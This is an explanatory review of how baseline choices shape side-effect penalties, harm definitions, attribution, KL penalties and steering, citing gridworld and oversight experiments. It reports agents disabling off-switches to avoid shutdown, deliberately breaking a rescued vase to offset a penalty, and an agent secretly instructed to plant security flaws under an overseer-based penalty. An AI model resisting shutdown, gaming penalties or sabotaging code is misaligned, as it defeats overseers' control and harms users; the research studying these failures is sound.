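# The choice of baseline in impact penalties, attribution, harm definitions, KL anchoring and steering

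## What a baseline is and where alignment research uses one

A baseline is the reference point in a comparison. Suppose a patient finishes a course of treatment with a health score of 6. The score was 5 before the treatment, and it would have been 8 with no treatment or 7 with standard care. The treatment's effect is +1 relative to the starting score, −2 relative to no treatment, and −1 relative to standard care. Reading off the final score alone amounts to using a baseline of zero, which gives +6.

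All four calculations are correct, and they describe the same patient. Whether the treatment "worked" depends on the reference used, which people often don't state. Alignment research, the study of how to get artificial intelligence (AI) systems to act as people intend, has the same problem. Researchers want to know how much a system has changed its surroundings, whether it has harmed someone, which part of an input led to its answer, how far training has moved it, and how strongly it shows some trait. Each of these is a comparison, so researchers have to choose a baseline.

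### The general form

Such a comparison has an actual value, a reference value, and a rule that turns the gap between them into a number. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, separated the last two for the case of an agent that disturbs its environment. They call the reference the baseline and the rule the deviation measure, and they point out that a designer can choose each without settling the other. The health score shows what that freedom amounts to:

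| Baseline | Reference value | Plain subtraction | Losses only | Any change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score before treatment | 5 | +1 | 0 | 1 |
| Score without treatment | 8 | −2 | 2 | 2 |
| Score under standard care | 7 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Zero | 0 | +6 | 0 | 6 |

Plain subtraction keeps the sign of the difference. The losses-only rule counts only shortfalls, which suits someone who cares about harm. The any-change rule treats a gain and a loss of equal size alike, so a point gained on the old score counts the same as a point lost against standard care. A badly chosen rule can do as much damage as a badly chosen baseline. For example, one rule that Krakovna and colleagues tested gives an agent the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred.

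The reference values also differ in how we can know them. The 5 is a measurement, zero is a convention of the scale, and the 8 and the 7 are counterfactual, meaning they describe what would have happened had something been different. Nobody can observe the same patient both taking a drug and going without it, so a counterfactual baseline must come from a causal model, and errors in that model carry over to the verdict.

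A baseline can also be a set of reference points. *Explaining the "Why"* (2026), a paper on breaking down the change in a measured quantity, treats last month or last year as the natural reference for ordinary business comparisons, but recommends averaging the result over many reference points when a single one is noisy or arbitrary.

In ordinary speech, context usually supplies the baseline. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, observe that "was this treatment effective?" can't be answered without specifying "compared to what". They give the example of a doctor who gives no treatment, although guidelines require one, and whose patient dies. Most people would compare the doctor's inaction with the required treatment, which makes the expected harm greater than zero. For a passer-by with no duty of care who also does nothing, the baseline is no treatment, so the harm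 is exactly zero. The baselines differ, even though both people did the same thing, because more could be expected of the doctor.

### Agents, policies, distributions and activations

Most of the remaining vocabulary comes from machine learning. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, introduces part of it using a thermostat as an example. The thermostat is an agent, a system that observes its surroundings and acts on them, here by switching a heater on or off. Its reward is a number that scores the result, 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it observes, such as "heater on below 70, off otherwise". Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy by trial and error to increase the reward.

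A chatbot fits the same description. The user's prompt is the situation, the reply is the action, and the language model is the policy. The model assigns a probability to every reply it could give, and these probabilities add up to 1, forming a probability distribution. Researchers usually measure how far one model has drifted from another by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between their distributions.

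Suppose a model can answer a question only with yes or no. The old version gives each answer a probability of 0.5, and after training the new version gives yes 0.9 and no 0.1. To compute the KL divergence, we multiply each answer's new probability by the natural logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one, then add the results. This gives 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. Two identical distributions would give 0. If the old version had already given yes a probability of 0.8, the divergence would be about 0.04, a tenth as much, even though the new model's behaviour would be the same.

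The order of the two distributions also matters. If the old version supplies the weights and the new one is the reference, the divergence is 0.51 instead of 0.37. KL divergence is therefore not strictly a distance, though Lambert notes that practitioners call it "KL distance".

The last term concerns what happens inside a model. A neural network, the kind of program behind current language models, turns an input into an output through many layers of arithmetic, and the numbers it computes along the way are its activations. The activations at any one layer form a long list, which we can picture as a point in a space with many dimensions. Some traits of a model's replies, such as flattery, correspond roughly to directions in that space.

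### The five areas

Impact penalties are meant to discourage agents from causing damage while they do their tasks. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that must carry a box across a room without breaking vases, even though no rule mentions vases. The penalty lowers the agent's reward according to how much the world differs from a baseline, which may be the world at the start, the world if the agent had never acted, or the world if it had skipped only its last action.

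Definitions of harm compare how a person fares after an action with how that person would have fared under a default action. Richens and colleagues mention a placebo, the standard clinical policy and no treatment as possible defaults. *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument* (2025) builds the existing standard of care into its definition.

Attribution methods score how much each part of an input contributed to a model's output. For a loan decision, they might score the applicant's income and existing debt. They compare the output on the real input with the output when some information is missing, and the baseline is what replaces the missing part. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists all zeros, the average input, an example drawn from the training data and a blurred image among the common choices. Ablation makes the same kind of substitution for an activation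 inside the network.

KL penalties compare a model in training with a reference policy, usually a copy saved before this stage of training began. They are standard in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a separate reward model, fitted to people's preferences, scores the replies. Training can exploit the reward model's errors, and the penalty is meant to limit this. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes it, the policy can still improve its reward but is penalized for raising the probability of replies that were unlikely under the reference.

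Steering changes a model's behaviour without retraining by adding a steering vector to its activations. Researchers commonly compute this vector as the difference between the average activations over replies that show a trait and the average over replies that suppress it. To measure how much of the trait a model shows, they also need a zero point, an activation value that counts as none of it.

### Baselines in reports and baselines in objectives

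People normally compute attribution scores and harm assessments after the fact, and the results don't change how the system under study behaves. In a small example from Sarpong and Commey, a model multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1, and outputs 1. If the baseline sets both inputs to 0, a standard attribution method gives each input half the credit. If the baseline is 1 for the first input and 0 for the second, the second gets all the credit, since only the second has changed. Sarpong and Commey call each answer valid relative to its baseline. A reader who doesn't know which baseline produced the scores may draw a false conclusion and act on it, but any damage then results from the decision of a person who could have asked which baseline was used.

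Impact penalties, KL penalties and steering use a baseline to shape what a system does, so a poor choice of baseline directly changes its behaviour. Krakovna and colleagues showed this in gridworlds, which are toy environments made of a few squares. In one, a conveyor belt carries a sushi dish towards a hungry person, who will eat it if it arrives. The agent is rewarded for reaching a goal square, and it can get there just as quickly without touching the dish. With no penalty, the agent mostly left the dish alone. When the penalty compared the world with its starting state, the agent took the dish off the belt under two of the three deviation measures, because an eaten dish counts as an irreversible change from that state.

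Replacing the starting state with a world in which the agent does nothing fixed this problem, because the person eats the sushi in that world too. But it caused a problem in another conveyor belt environment, where the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase that would otherwise fall and break. Under most versions of the penalty, the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, so it broke as it would have in the baseline.

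Krakovna and colleagues offer these very simple environments as a proof of concept. They show that the effect can happen, and the health score example helps explain when. A system might choose between the treatment, no treatment and standard care, which lead to scores of 6, 8 and 7, and receive the score minus a baseline as its reward. With a baseline of 5, the rewards are 1, 3 and 2; with a baseline of 8, they are −2, 0 and −1. No treatment has the highest reward both times because subtracting the same number from every score doesn't change their order. Richens and colleagues apply the same fact to medical decisions, where choosing the treatment with the largest average improvement over no treatment is equivalent to choosing the one with the best average outcome.

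Suppose instead that the system loses one point for every point of change from the baseline, up or down, and that nothing else affects its score. With a baseline of 5, it loses one point if it treats the patient and three if it doesn't, so it chooses treatment and leaves the patient at 6 when 8 was possible. With a baseline of 8, it loses nothing by withholding treatment, so it does that. A baseline inside an objective can therefore have no effect on the choice under plain subtraction but determine the choice under another rule. It can also matter under plain subtraction if the reference value differs between options.

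The same quantity can serve as a measurement or as part of an objective. Richens and colleagues first define harm as something to assess, then subtract a weighted amount of it from the value of an outcome, so that a system maximising the result will trade some benefit for less harm. KL divergence is part of the training objective in most RLHF implementations, and Lambert adds that researchers also monitor it during training, since a very large value can point to a bug or a broken model. A steering vector can push a model towards a trait, or it can be used to measure, just before the model starts its reply, how strongly the trait is about to appear. A reference point that is good enough for measurement may not be good enough for steering, because any error then affects the model's behaviour and not just the reading.

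Researchers disagree about which baseline to use. The favoured baseline is the agent's own inaction in work on side effects, a default outcome in work on harm, missing information in attribution, a trusted model in RLHF, and a zero point for behaviour in steering. A sixth view is that no baseline is privileged. Researchers also disagree about when changing the baseline changes the verdict, whether a baseline must itself be good or need only show what the agent caused, whether it should stay fixed or move, and what happens when it lies outside familiar cases. Another question is whether a defect found in one of these areas actually occurs in the others or only seems as if it should.

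## Side-effect penalties compare the agent with its own inaction

Designers can usually say what an agent should do, but they can't list everything it should leave alone. An AI told to filter spam could succeed by shutting down the internet. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) uses this example to motivate keeping the AI's simple goal but penalizing it for changing the world in any important way. Its objective is U = u − μR, where u scores the goal, R scores the impact and μ sets how heavily the impact counts.

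"Low Impact Artificial Intelligences" measures impact by comparison with a world in which the AI was never successfully turned on. In its setup, the start signal travels along a wire through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it, which gives that world a real probability. The AI compares what it expects of the world if the signal got through with what it expects if the signal was blocked. Both are ordinary conditional probabilities, so this version doesn't strictly need a counterfactual, though later versions do.

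Inaction is an appealing baseline largely because it separates what the agent is responsible for from what would happen anyway. People eat dinner and clock hands move whether or not an agent is present, so it makes little sense to hold the agent responsible for either. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, concede that doing nothing can lead to bad outcomes, but argue that the agent doesn't cause them, so they aren't its side effects. The baseline is meant to filter out such outcomes. It is also easy to specify. The same baseline works for a robot that carries boxes and an agent that removes a computer virus, and the designer doesn't have to describe what people value in either case. An agent that is unsure what it might break can always do nothing and incur no penalty.

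*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) adds that designers will get rewards wrong and then want to correct them. They can redirect a factory robot that has gone to the wrong place, but correcting the reward is too late if the robot has already broken expensive equipment. So the agent should preserve the options that would have existed if it had done nothing, including options for goals nobody has given it yet.

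### The penalty and its three baselines

In the formulation that Krakovna and colleagues use to compare baselines, the agent receives at each step

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β·d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

where r is the task reward for taking action a in state s, s′ is the baseline state at the same moment, d is the deviation measure and β is a weight. Because this is a penalty and not a ban, the agent can still make an omelette. The omelette earns enough to cover the cost of breaking eggs, whereas breaking a vase to save a few steps doesn't pay. The weight is hard to set, however. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine a designer who starts with a weight so high that the AI does nothing and then lowers it little by little. The designer might take a million steps without any effect, and the next one might skip the useful range and land in the dangerous one.

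The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began. The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since then. Krakovna and colleagues compute it by repeating a "no-op", an action equivalent to being switched off for one step. Repeating no-ops differs slightly from never having been deployed, because an agent's presence alone can affect its surroundings. Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which is the world as it would be if the agent had done everything it did except its last action.

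Turner and colleagues interpret each baseline as an assumption about how the world comes to suit people. Choosing the starting state assumes that the world already suited people when the agent arrived. Choosing inaction assumes that processes already under way will make it suit them. Choosing stepwise inaction assumes that people and other processes keep adjusting the world in response to what the agent does.

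In an environment called Sushi, the starting-state baseline led the agent to take a person's food off the belt. This is called interference: the agent prevents a change it didn't cause because the change counts as a deviation from the baseline. The task reward is the same whether or not the agent takes the dish, so even a small penalty can determine what it does. The inaction baseline removes the incentive to interfere.

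The Vase environment shows a flaw in the inaction baseline. The agent earns 50 points for taking a vase off the belt, and the episode lasts 20 steps. Say the penalty is 5 points for every step on which the vase is whole in reality but broken in the baseline. If the vase would have broken at step 4, an agent that rescues it and then stands still is penalized for 16 steps, so it loses 80 points and ends with −30. An agent that rescues the vase, collects the reward and puts it straight back on the belt might be penalized for only 3 steps and end with 35. This is called offsetting, and the agent does it because the penalty for a single rescue recurs at each step.

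Under the stepwise baseline, the agent loses 5 points once, when it performs the rescue. Afterwards it compares standing still with standing still, which adds no penalty, so it ends with 45 points. It would lose another 5 if it put the vase back.

### Measuring the deviation

Besides a baseline, the designer has to choose a measure of deviation from it. Armstrong and Levinstein considered describing the world with billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, and penalising the largest change in the probability of any combination of them. They also considered comparing the two distributions over worlds directly, but found that KL divergence fails. The AI is certainly on in one distribution and certainly off in the other, so the divergence is infinite whatever the AI does.

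The measures that researchers have tested are based instead on what remains possible, which they all define using reachability. The reachability of state y from state x is the expected value of γ raised to the number of steps the best route takes, where γ is a discount factor of at most 1. With γ = 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90, and an unreachable state has a reachability of 0. With γ = 1, any state the agent can reach with certainty has a reachability of 1, however far away it is.

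Unreachability is 1 minus the reachability of the baseline state from the current state, so it measures how hard it would be to get back to the baseline. Once the agent has done anything irreversible, the measure is at its maximum of 1, and further damage doesn't increase the penalty.

Relative reachability fixes this by averaging over all states how much less reachable each one is from the current state than from the baseline, counting any gain as zero. In the Box environment, a box blocks the way to the goal. The agent can take a short path that pushes the box irreversibly into a corner, or a slightly longer one that pushes it to the side. Neither choice lets the agent restore the exact starting arrangement, so unreachability is 1 for both. Suppose that with γ = 1 the sideways push makes 10 of 100 states unreachable and the corner push 40. Relative reachability is then 0.1 for the sideways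 push and 0.4 for the corner push.

Turner and colleagues proposed a measure called attainable utility, which uses goals instead of states. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random, and the measure is the average absolute change in how much reward the agent could collect under each. Relative reachability is close to a special case with one goal for each state. The method built on attainable utility is called attainable utility preservation.

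Turner and colleagues penalise an agent for becoming more able to achieve things so that it has less reason to avoid shutdown. Suppose the agent would be switched off if it did nothing. If it hides in the factory instead, it becomes more able to achieve almost any goal than in the baseline. A losses-only rule would not penalise this gain, but an any-change rule would penalise it heavily. Krakovna and colleagues point out that an any-change rule also discourages the agent from making changes people would welcome.

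The baseline tends to cause interference and offsetting, while the measure tends to make the agent indifferent to the size of the damage. The experiments showed that the measure can also hide a fault of the baseline.

### Why the stepwise baseline needs rollouts

A penalty that compares each action with doing nothing at that step misses delayed damage. If the agent puts a vase on the conveyor belt, the vase is still whole one step later, so the penalty at that moment may be small. By the time the vase falls off and breaks, it would have broken even if the agent had skipped its latest action, so the baseline also includes the broken vase.

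The remedy is an inaction rollout. The agent uses a model of the environment to simulate two futures in which it takes no further action, one starting after its latest action and the other after a no-op in its place. The vase breaks in the first future but not in the second, so the agent is penalized when it puts the vase on the belt. Turner and colleagues compare the two futures at a single later moment, which is simple but misses anything that happens after that moment. Krakovna and colleagues compare them at every later step, with a discount.

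Turner and colleagues use an off-switch example to show how much the rollout matters. An auxiliary goal gives 1 point for each step the agent stays on, and the agent will be shut down unless it disables the switch within two steps. With a discount of 0.996, the agent can get 250 points if it disables the switch at the first step. If it does nothing at that step, it can still get 249, because the calculation assumes that it will act optimally afterwards and disable the switch at the next step. The penalty for escaping shutdown is therefore only 1 point. With a rollout of continued inaction, the agent compares staying on with being shut down, so the penalty is far larger.

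In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) point out a weakness of rollouts. An agent considering a jump would have to assess it by imagining that it jumps and then does nothing, not even to land safely. They suggest rolling out the agent's current policy after the action instead, but don't test this.

### The gridworld comparison

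In the 2019 version of their paper on relative reachability, Krakovna and colleagues tested every combination of the three baselines and three measures. They tested unreachability and relative reachability with a discount factor γ of 0.99 and of 1, but attainable utility only with 0.99, because the undiscounted version had trouble converging. They also tested losses-only and any-change versions of relative reachability and attainable utility. The agent used tabular Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated values for each action in each state. It explored less and less over 9,000 episodes, then not at all for the last 1,000. It learned from experience which states it could reach, but a perfect model supplied the outcomes of inaction.

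A performance function hidden from the agent recorded whether it did the task safely. The researchers rescaled this score so that 1 meant the desired behaviour and 0 the unsafe one, and averaged it over 20 runs. For each penalty they tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one with the best hidden performance. A failure therefore means that none of the eight weights fixed the problem. Successes show the penalty at its best, because a real designer couldn't tune the weight against a score of true safety.

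Besides Sushi, Vase and Box, they used an environment in which the agent could disable an off-switch to avoid interruption. They didn't run the stepwise baseline there because their way of computing rollouts didn't suit it. The table lists the environments in which each penalty failed.

| Deviation measure | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction (off-switch not run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability, γ = 0.99 | Box | Vase, Box | Box |
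| Unreachability, γ = 1 | Box | Box | Box |
| Relative reachability, γ = 0.99, losses only | Sushi | Vase, off-switch | none |
| Relative reachability, γ = 0.99, any change | Sushi | Vase | none |
| Relative reachability, γ = 1, losses only | Sushi | Off-switch | none |
| Relative reachability, γ = 1, any change | Sushi | Vase | none |
| Attainable utility, losses only | Sushi | Vase (at times), off-switch | none |
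| Attainable utility, any change | Sushi | Vase | none |

An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 in Sushi and 0.98 in Vase, so in those environments a badly designed penalty was worse than none. In Box, where the agent needed a penalty, it scored 0 without one.

Two of the successes are weak evidence for the baseline involved. Unreachability with the starting-state baseline passes Sushi only because the agent can't get back to the start whatever it does, so the penalty is always at its maximum and has no influence. Undiscounted relative reachability passes Vase with the inaction baseline, if it counts only losses, because taking a vase off a belt is reversible and so incurs no penalty that the agent could escape by offsetting.

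Turner and colleagues changed one component at a time, which gives cleaner evidence. Their agents planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model and used 30 randomly drawn auxiliary goals. The five test environments covered a crate that could end up in a corner, a pacing human, an off-switch, a vase on a belt, and a pallet on its way to a person. The full method, with the stepwise baseline and the any-change rule, passed all five. With the inaction baseline, the agent failed only the vase test, because it put the vase back on the belt. With the losses-only rule, it failed only the off-switch test, because it disabled the switch. With the starting-state baseline, it stopped the pallet and disabled the off-switch.

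That last result conflicts with the experiments by Krakovna and colleagues, in which the agent left the off-switch alone under every starting-state penalty. Turner and colleagues found that their starting-state agent left it alone only when the weight was above 1. Their default was 0.67, so the weight may explain the conflict. The two sets of experiments agree on interference and offsetting.

The researchers designed these environments to expose faults they already suspected. The stepwise baseline had no failures in them, which shows only that it avoids those faults. Four of the same researchers soon helped find a different fault in it.

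### When offsetting is wanted

In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues recommended returning to a baseline that runs from the start of the episode. They argued from the example of an agent that leaves a door open on its way out, which lets the wind break a vase. The stepwise baseline gives the agent no incentive to go back and close the door.

That paper also formally defined interference. A side-effect term gives the agent an incentive to interfere if, with the task reward set to zero, some policy scores higher than the baseline policy. To remove that incentive, Krakovna and colleagues reward the agent for keeping possible future tasks achievable, but only as far as an imaginary agent starting from the baseline state could also achieve them. If the real agent could reach a goal in three steps and the imaginary one in five, the real agent gets credit only for reaching it in five. It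 therefore gains nothing from being better placed than the baseline, and they prove that this method eliminates the incentive to interfere in deterministic environments.

In Sushi, an agent rewarded for future tasks interfered in every episode without this comparison, but never did with it. When a small neural network estimated the values, the interference rate was 0.64 per episode without the comparison and 0.05 with it. The method worked less well in a harder puzzle, where the network version caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent with no penalty.

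Running the baseline from the start brings back both useful and harmful offsetting. Lindner and colleagues propose separating them by what the agent reverses. In general, they say, offsetting is welcome when it reverses something instrumental to the task and unwelcome when it reverses a consequence of completing it. The agent should close the door, which was open only as a means to the task, but leave the vase intact, because protecting it was the reason for the task. None of the baselines above makes this distinction, since the stepwise baseline removes both kinds of offsetting and the inaction baseline permits both.

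As Lindner and colleagues describe it, Krakovna and colleagues would permit all offsetting and have the designer reward every state in which the task stays done, so the agent would lose reward if it put the vase back. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent the agent from putting the vase back might also make it ignore real damage in those states. Some tasks also never reach a finished state and only accumulate reward along the way. And an agent that keeps receiving reward after it finishes its task has a reason to resist being switched off.

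Their own suggestion uses a causal graph, a diagram of which events cause which others. For a task with a clear goal state, the agent would leave the effects of reaching that state in place but could offset all others. They leave open how to extend this to tasks without a goal state, and they report no experiments. The proposal also loses part of the appeal of the inaction baseline, which is easy to specify without knowing why anyone wants the task done, because distinguishing the door from the vase requires a model of the task's purpose.

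*Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) uses a future-inaction baseline, the world in which the agent takes no further action. Naiff and Goel present it as a way to avoid counterfactuals, since the futures with and without the action are both still possible when the agent chooses. In practice it is equivalent to the stepwise baseline with rollouts, because both compare acting now and then stopping with stopping now.

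Naiff and Goel suggest a middle way, in which the agent commits to a plan for the next several steps and compares the whole plan with doing nothing over the same period. The agent then has a reason to close the door it opened earlier in the plan, but no reason to reverse what it did last year. They think this is roughly what people would want, since others may have made decisions that rely on an old change, and undoing it could hurt them. The result depends heavily on the plan's length. If the plan is long enough for the agent to put the vase back, the old problem returns, and damage that appears after the plan ends still isn't counted. Their paper is a review, so no experiment has yet shown that a suitable length exists.

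### Larger environments and later reference actions

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a larger test suite for side effects and judged that relative reachability and attainable utility preservation needed more research before anyone could apply them to large, changing environments. The suite builds on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. Its environments have billions of possible states, compared with dozens in the gridworlds.

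*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) used a single auxiliary goal to penalize side effects. The researchers defined this goal by training a small network to compress views of the game into one number. At every step, the agent was penalized for the difference between how well it could achieve the goal after its action and after a no-op. The researchers counted damage to certain fragile green patterns, which the task reward ignored, as side effects.

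In the one task where new cells kept appearing at random, the agent trained with attainable utility preservation earned 111% of the reward and caused 39% of the side effects of an agent trained without a penalty. A third agent, which lost points for every cell that differed from the starting state, wandered and usually earned no reward, as the gridworld results would suggest. In the three static tasks, the starting-state penalty protected the green patterns well, and in two of them it protected them better than attainable utility preservation did, but the agent trained with it earned less reward in all three.

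The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the baseline, because the starting-state agent also used a cruder deviation measure that treated moving a crate like any other change. In addition, the side-effect score compared the final green patterns with how they would have developed naturally, so the researchers judged the agents against something very like an inaction baseline. Still, the experiment showed that a no-op comparison can work without rollouts in an environment far too large for a table of states. Turner and colleagues also found that the agent stopped moving altogether when the penalty was heavy enough.

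Side-effect methods still typically penalise deviation from a state or trajectory in which the agent takes no action, according to *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026). But some environments have no action that amounts to doing nothing, and in others, such as driving, inaction is dangerous.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) extends attainable utility preservation to agents built on language models. It replaces attainable utilities with scores from several overseers, such as smaller language models, and penalises an action according to how far its scores differ from those of a designated fallback. The fallback can be inaction or some other action. In a set of text-based games with no way to pass a turn, it was the available action with the fewest ethical violations. On 300 real programming problems, it was a quick, minimal attempt to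 solve the same problem.

In the programming test, the researchers secretly told the main agent to plant a security flaw in about half of its most thorough solutions. With no oversight, 55% of the chosen solutions contained a flaw and 29% solved the problem. The system adjusts the penalty's weight after each outcome to keep flaws near a target rate. With a 10% target, flaws appeared in 9.7% of the chosen solutions, and 15.3% solved the problem. When the system always chose the fallback, 12% solved the problem and none contained a planted flaw.

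These experiments apply the penalty well beyond gridworlds, but the baseline has a different role in them. Overman and Bayati's guarantee depends on the assumption that the fallback does no harm, whereas a no-op baseline required only that the agent was not responsible for what happened without it. With each of the four fallbacks they tried on the programming problems, the rate of flaws stayed within 1.1 percentage points of the target. Much of that stability comes from the feedback, since the system raises the penalty whenever a flaw gets through, whichever fallback it uses. The gridworld agents had no such feedback, and changing their baseline was enough to change whether the vase broke.

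## Definitions of harm compare an outcome with a default

A definition of harm has to determine whether an action left a particular person worse off, whereas a side-effect penalty adds up changes to the world at large. Philosophers and legal theorists disagree about what to compare the person's condition with. Some compare it with how it was before the action, some with how it would have been without the action, and some with how it would have been if everyone had done what they owed that person. The first comparison resembles the starting-state baseline, and the second resembles the inaction baseline. The third resembles nothing in the gridworlds, because nobody owes anything to an object such as a vase on a belt.

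### How the person was before

The historical baseline is the person's own earlier condition. If a cat scratches someone who was comfortable a moment ago, that person is now worse off than before, so the scratch harmed them. According to Immerman's *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account*, the main attraction of this baseline is that it requires no claim about what would otherwise have happened. What would have happened is often hard to establish, and where chance is involved there may be no definite answer.

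The historical baseline works well when something else would have caused the same loss. *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals* (Perry, 2003) discusses a 1927 Wisconsin court case in which two separately started fires joined and burned down a house. Either fire alone would have destroyed the house, so on a counterfactual test neither fire harmed the owner. But he was clearly worse off than before the fires, and both were causes of his loss.

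The usual counterexample is a patient whose health is failing. In Immerman's version, a treatment slows the disease but doesn't stop it. The patient is worse off after the treatment than before it, so the treatment counts as a harm even though it helped. The baseline doesn't distinguish changes the action caused from changes already under way, which is also why the gridworld agent took the sushi off the belt.

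*What it means for an event to harm* (Zhou, 2024) defends the view that an event harms a person if it causes them to be worse off than they were before. If a treated patient declines because of the disease, the treatment isn't a harm. Immerman objects to this kind of account with the case of a pedestrian who skins her knee when someone pushes her out of the path of a car. The push caused the injury and she was unhurt before, so the account implies that the push harmed her, although it may have saved her life.

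Part of this disagreement is about what "harm" should cover. Zhou is defining harm in some respect, which includes a skinned knee, whereas Immerman is asking whether the push harmed her all things considered. But an overall verdict has to credit the push with preventing a collision. A comparison with her earlier condition doesn't seem able to do that, since the car hadn't hit her then either.

*A Hybrid Account of Harm* (Unruh, 2022) defends the historical baseline differently, by separating the state of being harmed from the act of harming. The failing patient suffers harm, but it doesn't follow that the doctor harmed them. Unruh accepts that a comparison with the past misses a baby born with a painful condition, who has never been better off. On the hybrid account, a person therefore suffers harm if their well-being is lower than it was, or if they are badly off in absolute terms, as the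 baby is. An absolute test alone would miss a brilliant professor who loses a few IQ points to a drug but is still doing well.

This identifies people in a harmed state but does not determine who put them there. An AI system choosing an action needs to know what difference the action would make. Unruh suggests that the counterfactual baseline is appealing because of such judgements about actions.

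### How the person would have been

On the counterfactual comparative account, an event harms someone if they would have been better off without it. Immerman calls this the most popular account of harm, and it handles both the failing patient and the pedestrian. It also matches clinical trials, which compare treated patients with untreated ones rather than with the same patients before treatment, so that the disease has the same time to progress in both groups.

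On this account, a lost gain is also a harm. Perry takes an example from the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, in which a kidnapper stops a model from entering a beauty pageant where she would have won a million dollars. Feinberg holds that she is no worse off than before the kidnapping, but much worse off than she would have been without it.

Counting lost gains as harm leads to the omission problem. Hanna (2016), in *Harm: Omission, Preemption, Freedom*, quotes the standard case from the philosopher Ben Bradley. Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, but the Joker persuades Batman to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so on the counterfactual account Batman harmed him. Most people would say Batman merely failed to benefit him.

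The preemption problem is the reverse, a harm that the account misses. In a version that Richens and colleagues discuss, Alice steals Bob's golf clubs, but if she hadn't, Eve would have stolen them a moment later. Bob would have lost the clubs anyway, so Alice didn't make him worse off, and Eve never took them. The account therefore implies that nobody harmed Bob, even though he was the victim of a theft.

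Sometimes the worse alternative is something the same person would have done. Immerman discusses a man who chokes someone in a rage, but would have dismembered his victim if he hadn't used techniques from anger management. The choking left the victim better off than the alternative, so by that comparison it wasn't a harm. Immerman concludes that a good baseline replaces the action with something neutral, and proposes asking how the victim would have fared if the agent had done nothing to them. This is close to the stepwise inaction baseline, though Immerman arrives at it from ethics. It gives the right result for the choking and for Batman, since Robin gets no clubs if Batman does nothing. It doesn't obviously give the right result for Bob, because Eve takes his clubs if Alice does nothing.

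Feinberg tried to solve the problem by comparing outcomes over a shorter period. Suppose a careless taxi driver has an accident that breaks a passenger's leg. The passenger misses his flight, which crashes and kills everyone on board. Feinberg says the driver harmed the passenger because, until the plane crashed, the passenger was worse off than he would have been without the accident. Perry objects that a counterfactual test includes everything that would have happened, so nothing justifies ending the comparison before the crash, which would have killed the passenger if he hadn't broken his leg.

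Counting an act as harmful if it leaves someone worse off by either baseline still misses some cases. Feinberg changes the kidnapping example so that a second gang would have abducted the model if the first hadn't. In this version she is no worse off than she was before, or than she would have been without the first gang, but Feinberg thinks it obvious that the kidnappers harmed her.

### What others owed the person

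The normative baseline is the condition the person would be in if others had met their obligations. Both gangs were obliged to leave the model free, so the fact that the second gang was waiting doesn't change the baseline. Alice was likewise obliged to leave Bob's clubs alone, whatever Eve was planning. Batman didn't owe Robin the clubs, so he did no harm by keeping them.

The best case for this baseline is another of Feinberg's examples. A doctor treats a patient and improves his condition, but through negligence she improves it less than she should have. He is better off than he was before and than he would have been without treatment, so he counts as harmed only in comparison with competent care. Perry points out that Feinberg has to reword his own test to get this result. The reworded test compares the patient's condition with what it would have been if the doctor had acted as she should,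 rather than if she hadn't acted at all.

Using what a person owed others as the baseline causes trouble when someone does everything right and still injures another person. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes a doctor who prescribes a medication to a patient, who then has a very rare allergic reaction that is far worse than the original illness. If the prescription was what the doctor owed the patient, the baseline is the same as what happened, and the harm is zero. This baseline is also hard to apply to accidents without an agent, such as a falling branch that injures someone, because a branch has no obligations.

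Each of the three baselines has problems when applied to children. A six-year-old whose parents keep her out of school is no worse off than before, and may even know a little more than she did last year, so the historical baseline misses the harm. The counterfactual baseline requires a guess at how she would have grown up otherwise. If the likely alternative was a worse home, neglect counts as a benefit. The normative baseline depends on what parents owe their children, and people often try to decide this by asking what would harm the children.

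The baseline could instead be the level of care and development that a child ought to have, whether or not anyone has failed in a duty. That covers the girl who misses school, but someone has to decide what level is acceptable. Another option is to keep several baselines and choose one to suit the purpose. Perry does something like this for the law. He defines harm historically but argues that courts should often set compensation by asking what would have happened without the wrong.

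### The default action as an input

*Counterfactual Harm* turns the counterfactual account into a formula and leaves the choice of baseline to the user. It starts from a causal model, in which each variable depends on its causes and on a random factor that stands for everything unobserved, such as a patient's genes. To work out what would have happened under the default action, we first infer what we can about the random factors from the actual outcome. We then keep those factors the same, replace the actual action with the default and calculate the new outcome.

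The harm of action a, in context x and with outcome y, is

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(y\* | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y\*) − U(a, x, y)}

where ā is the default action, y\* is an outcome it might have produced, P is the probability of that outcome given what actually happened, and U measures how well off the person is. The sum runs over all values of y\*. The maximum ensures that only shortfalls count, so this is the losses-only rule from the health score example with a counterfactual baseline. The formula for benefit is the same with the two utilities swapped.

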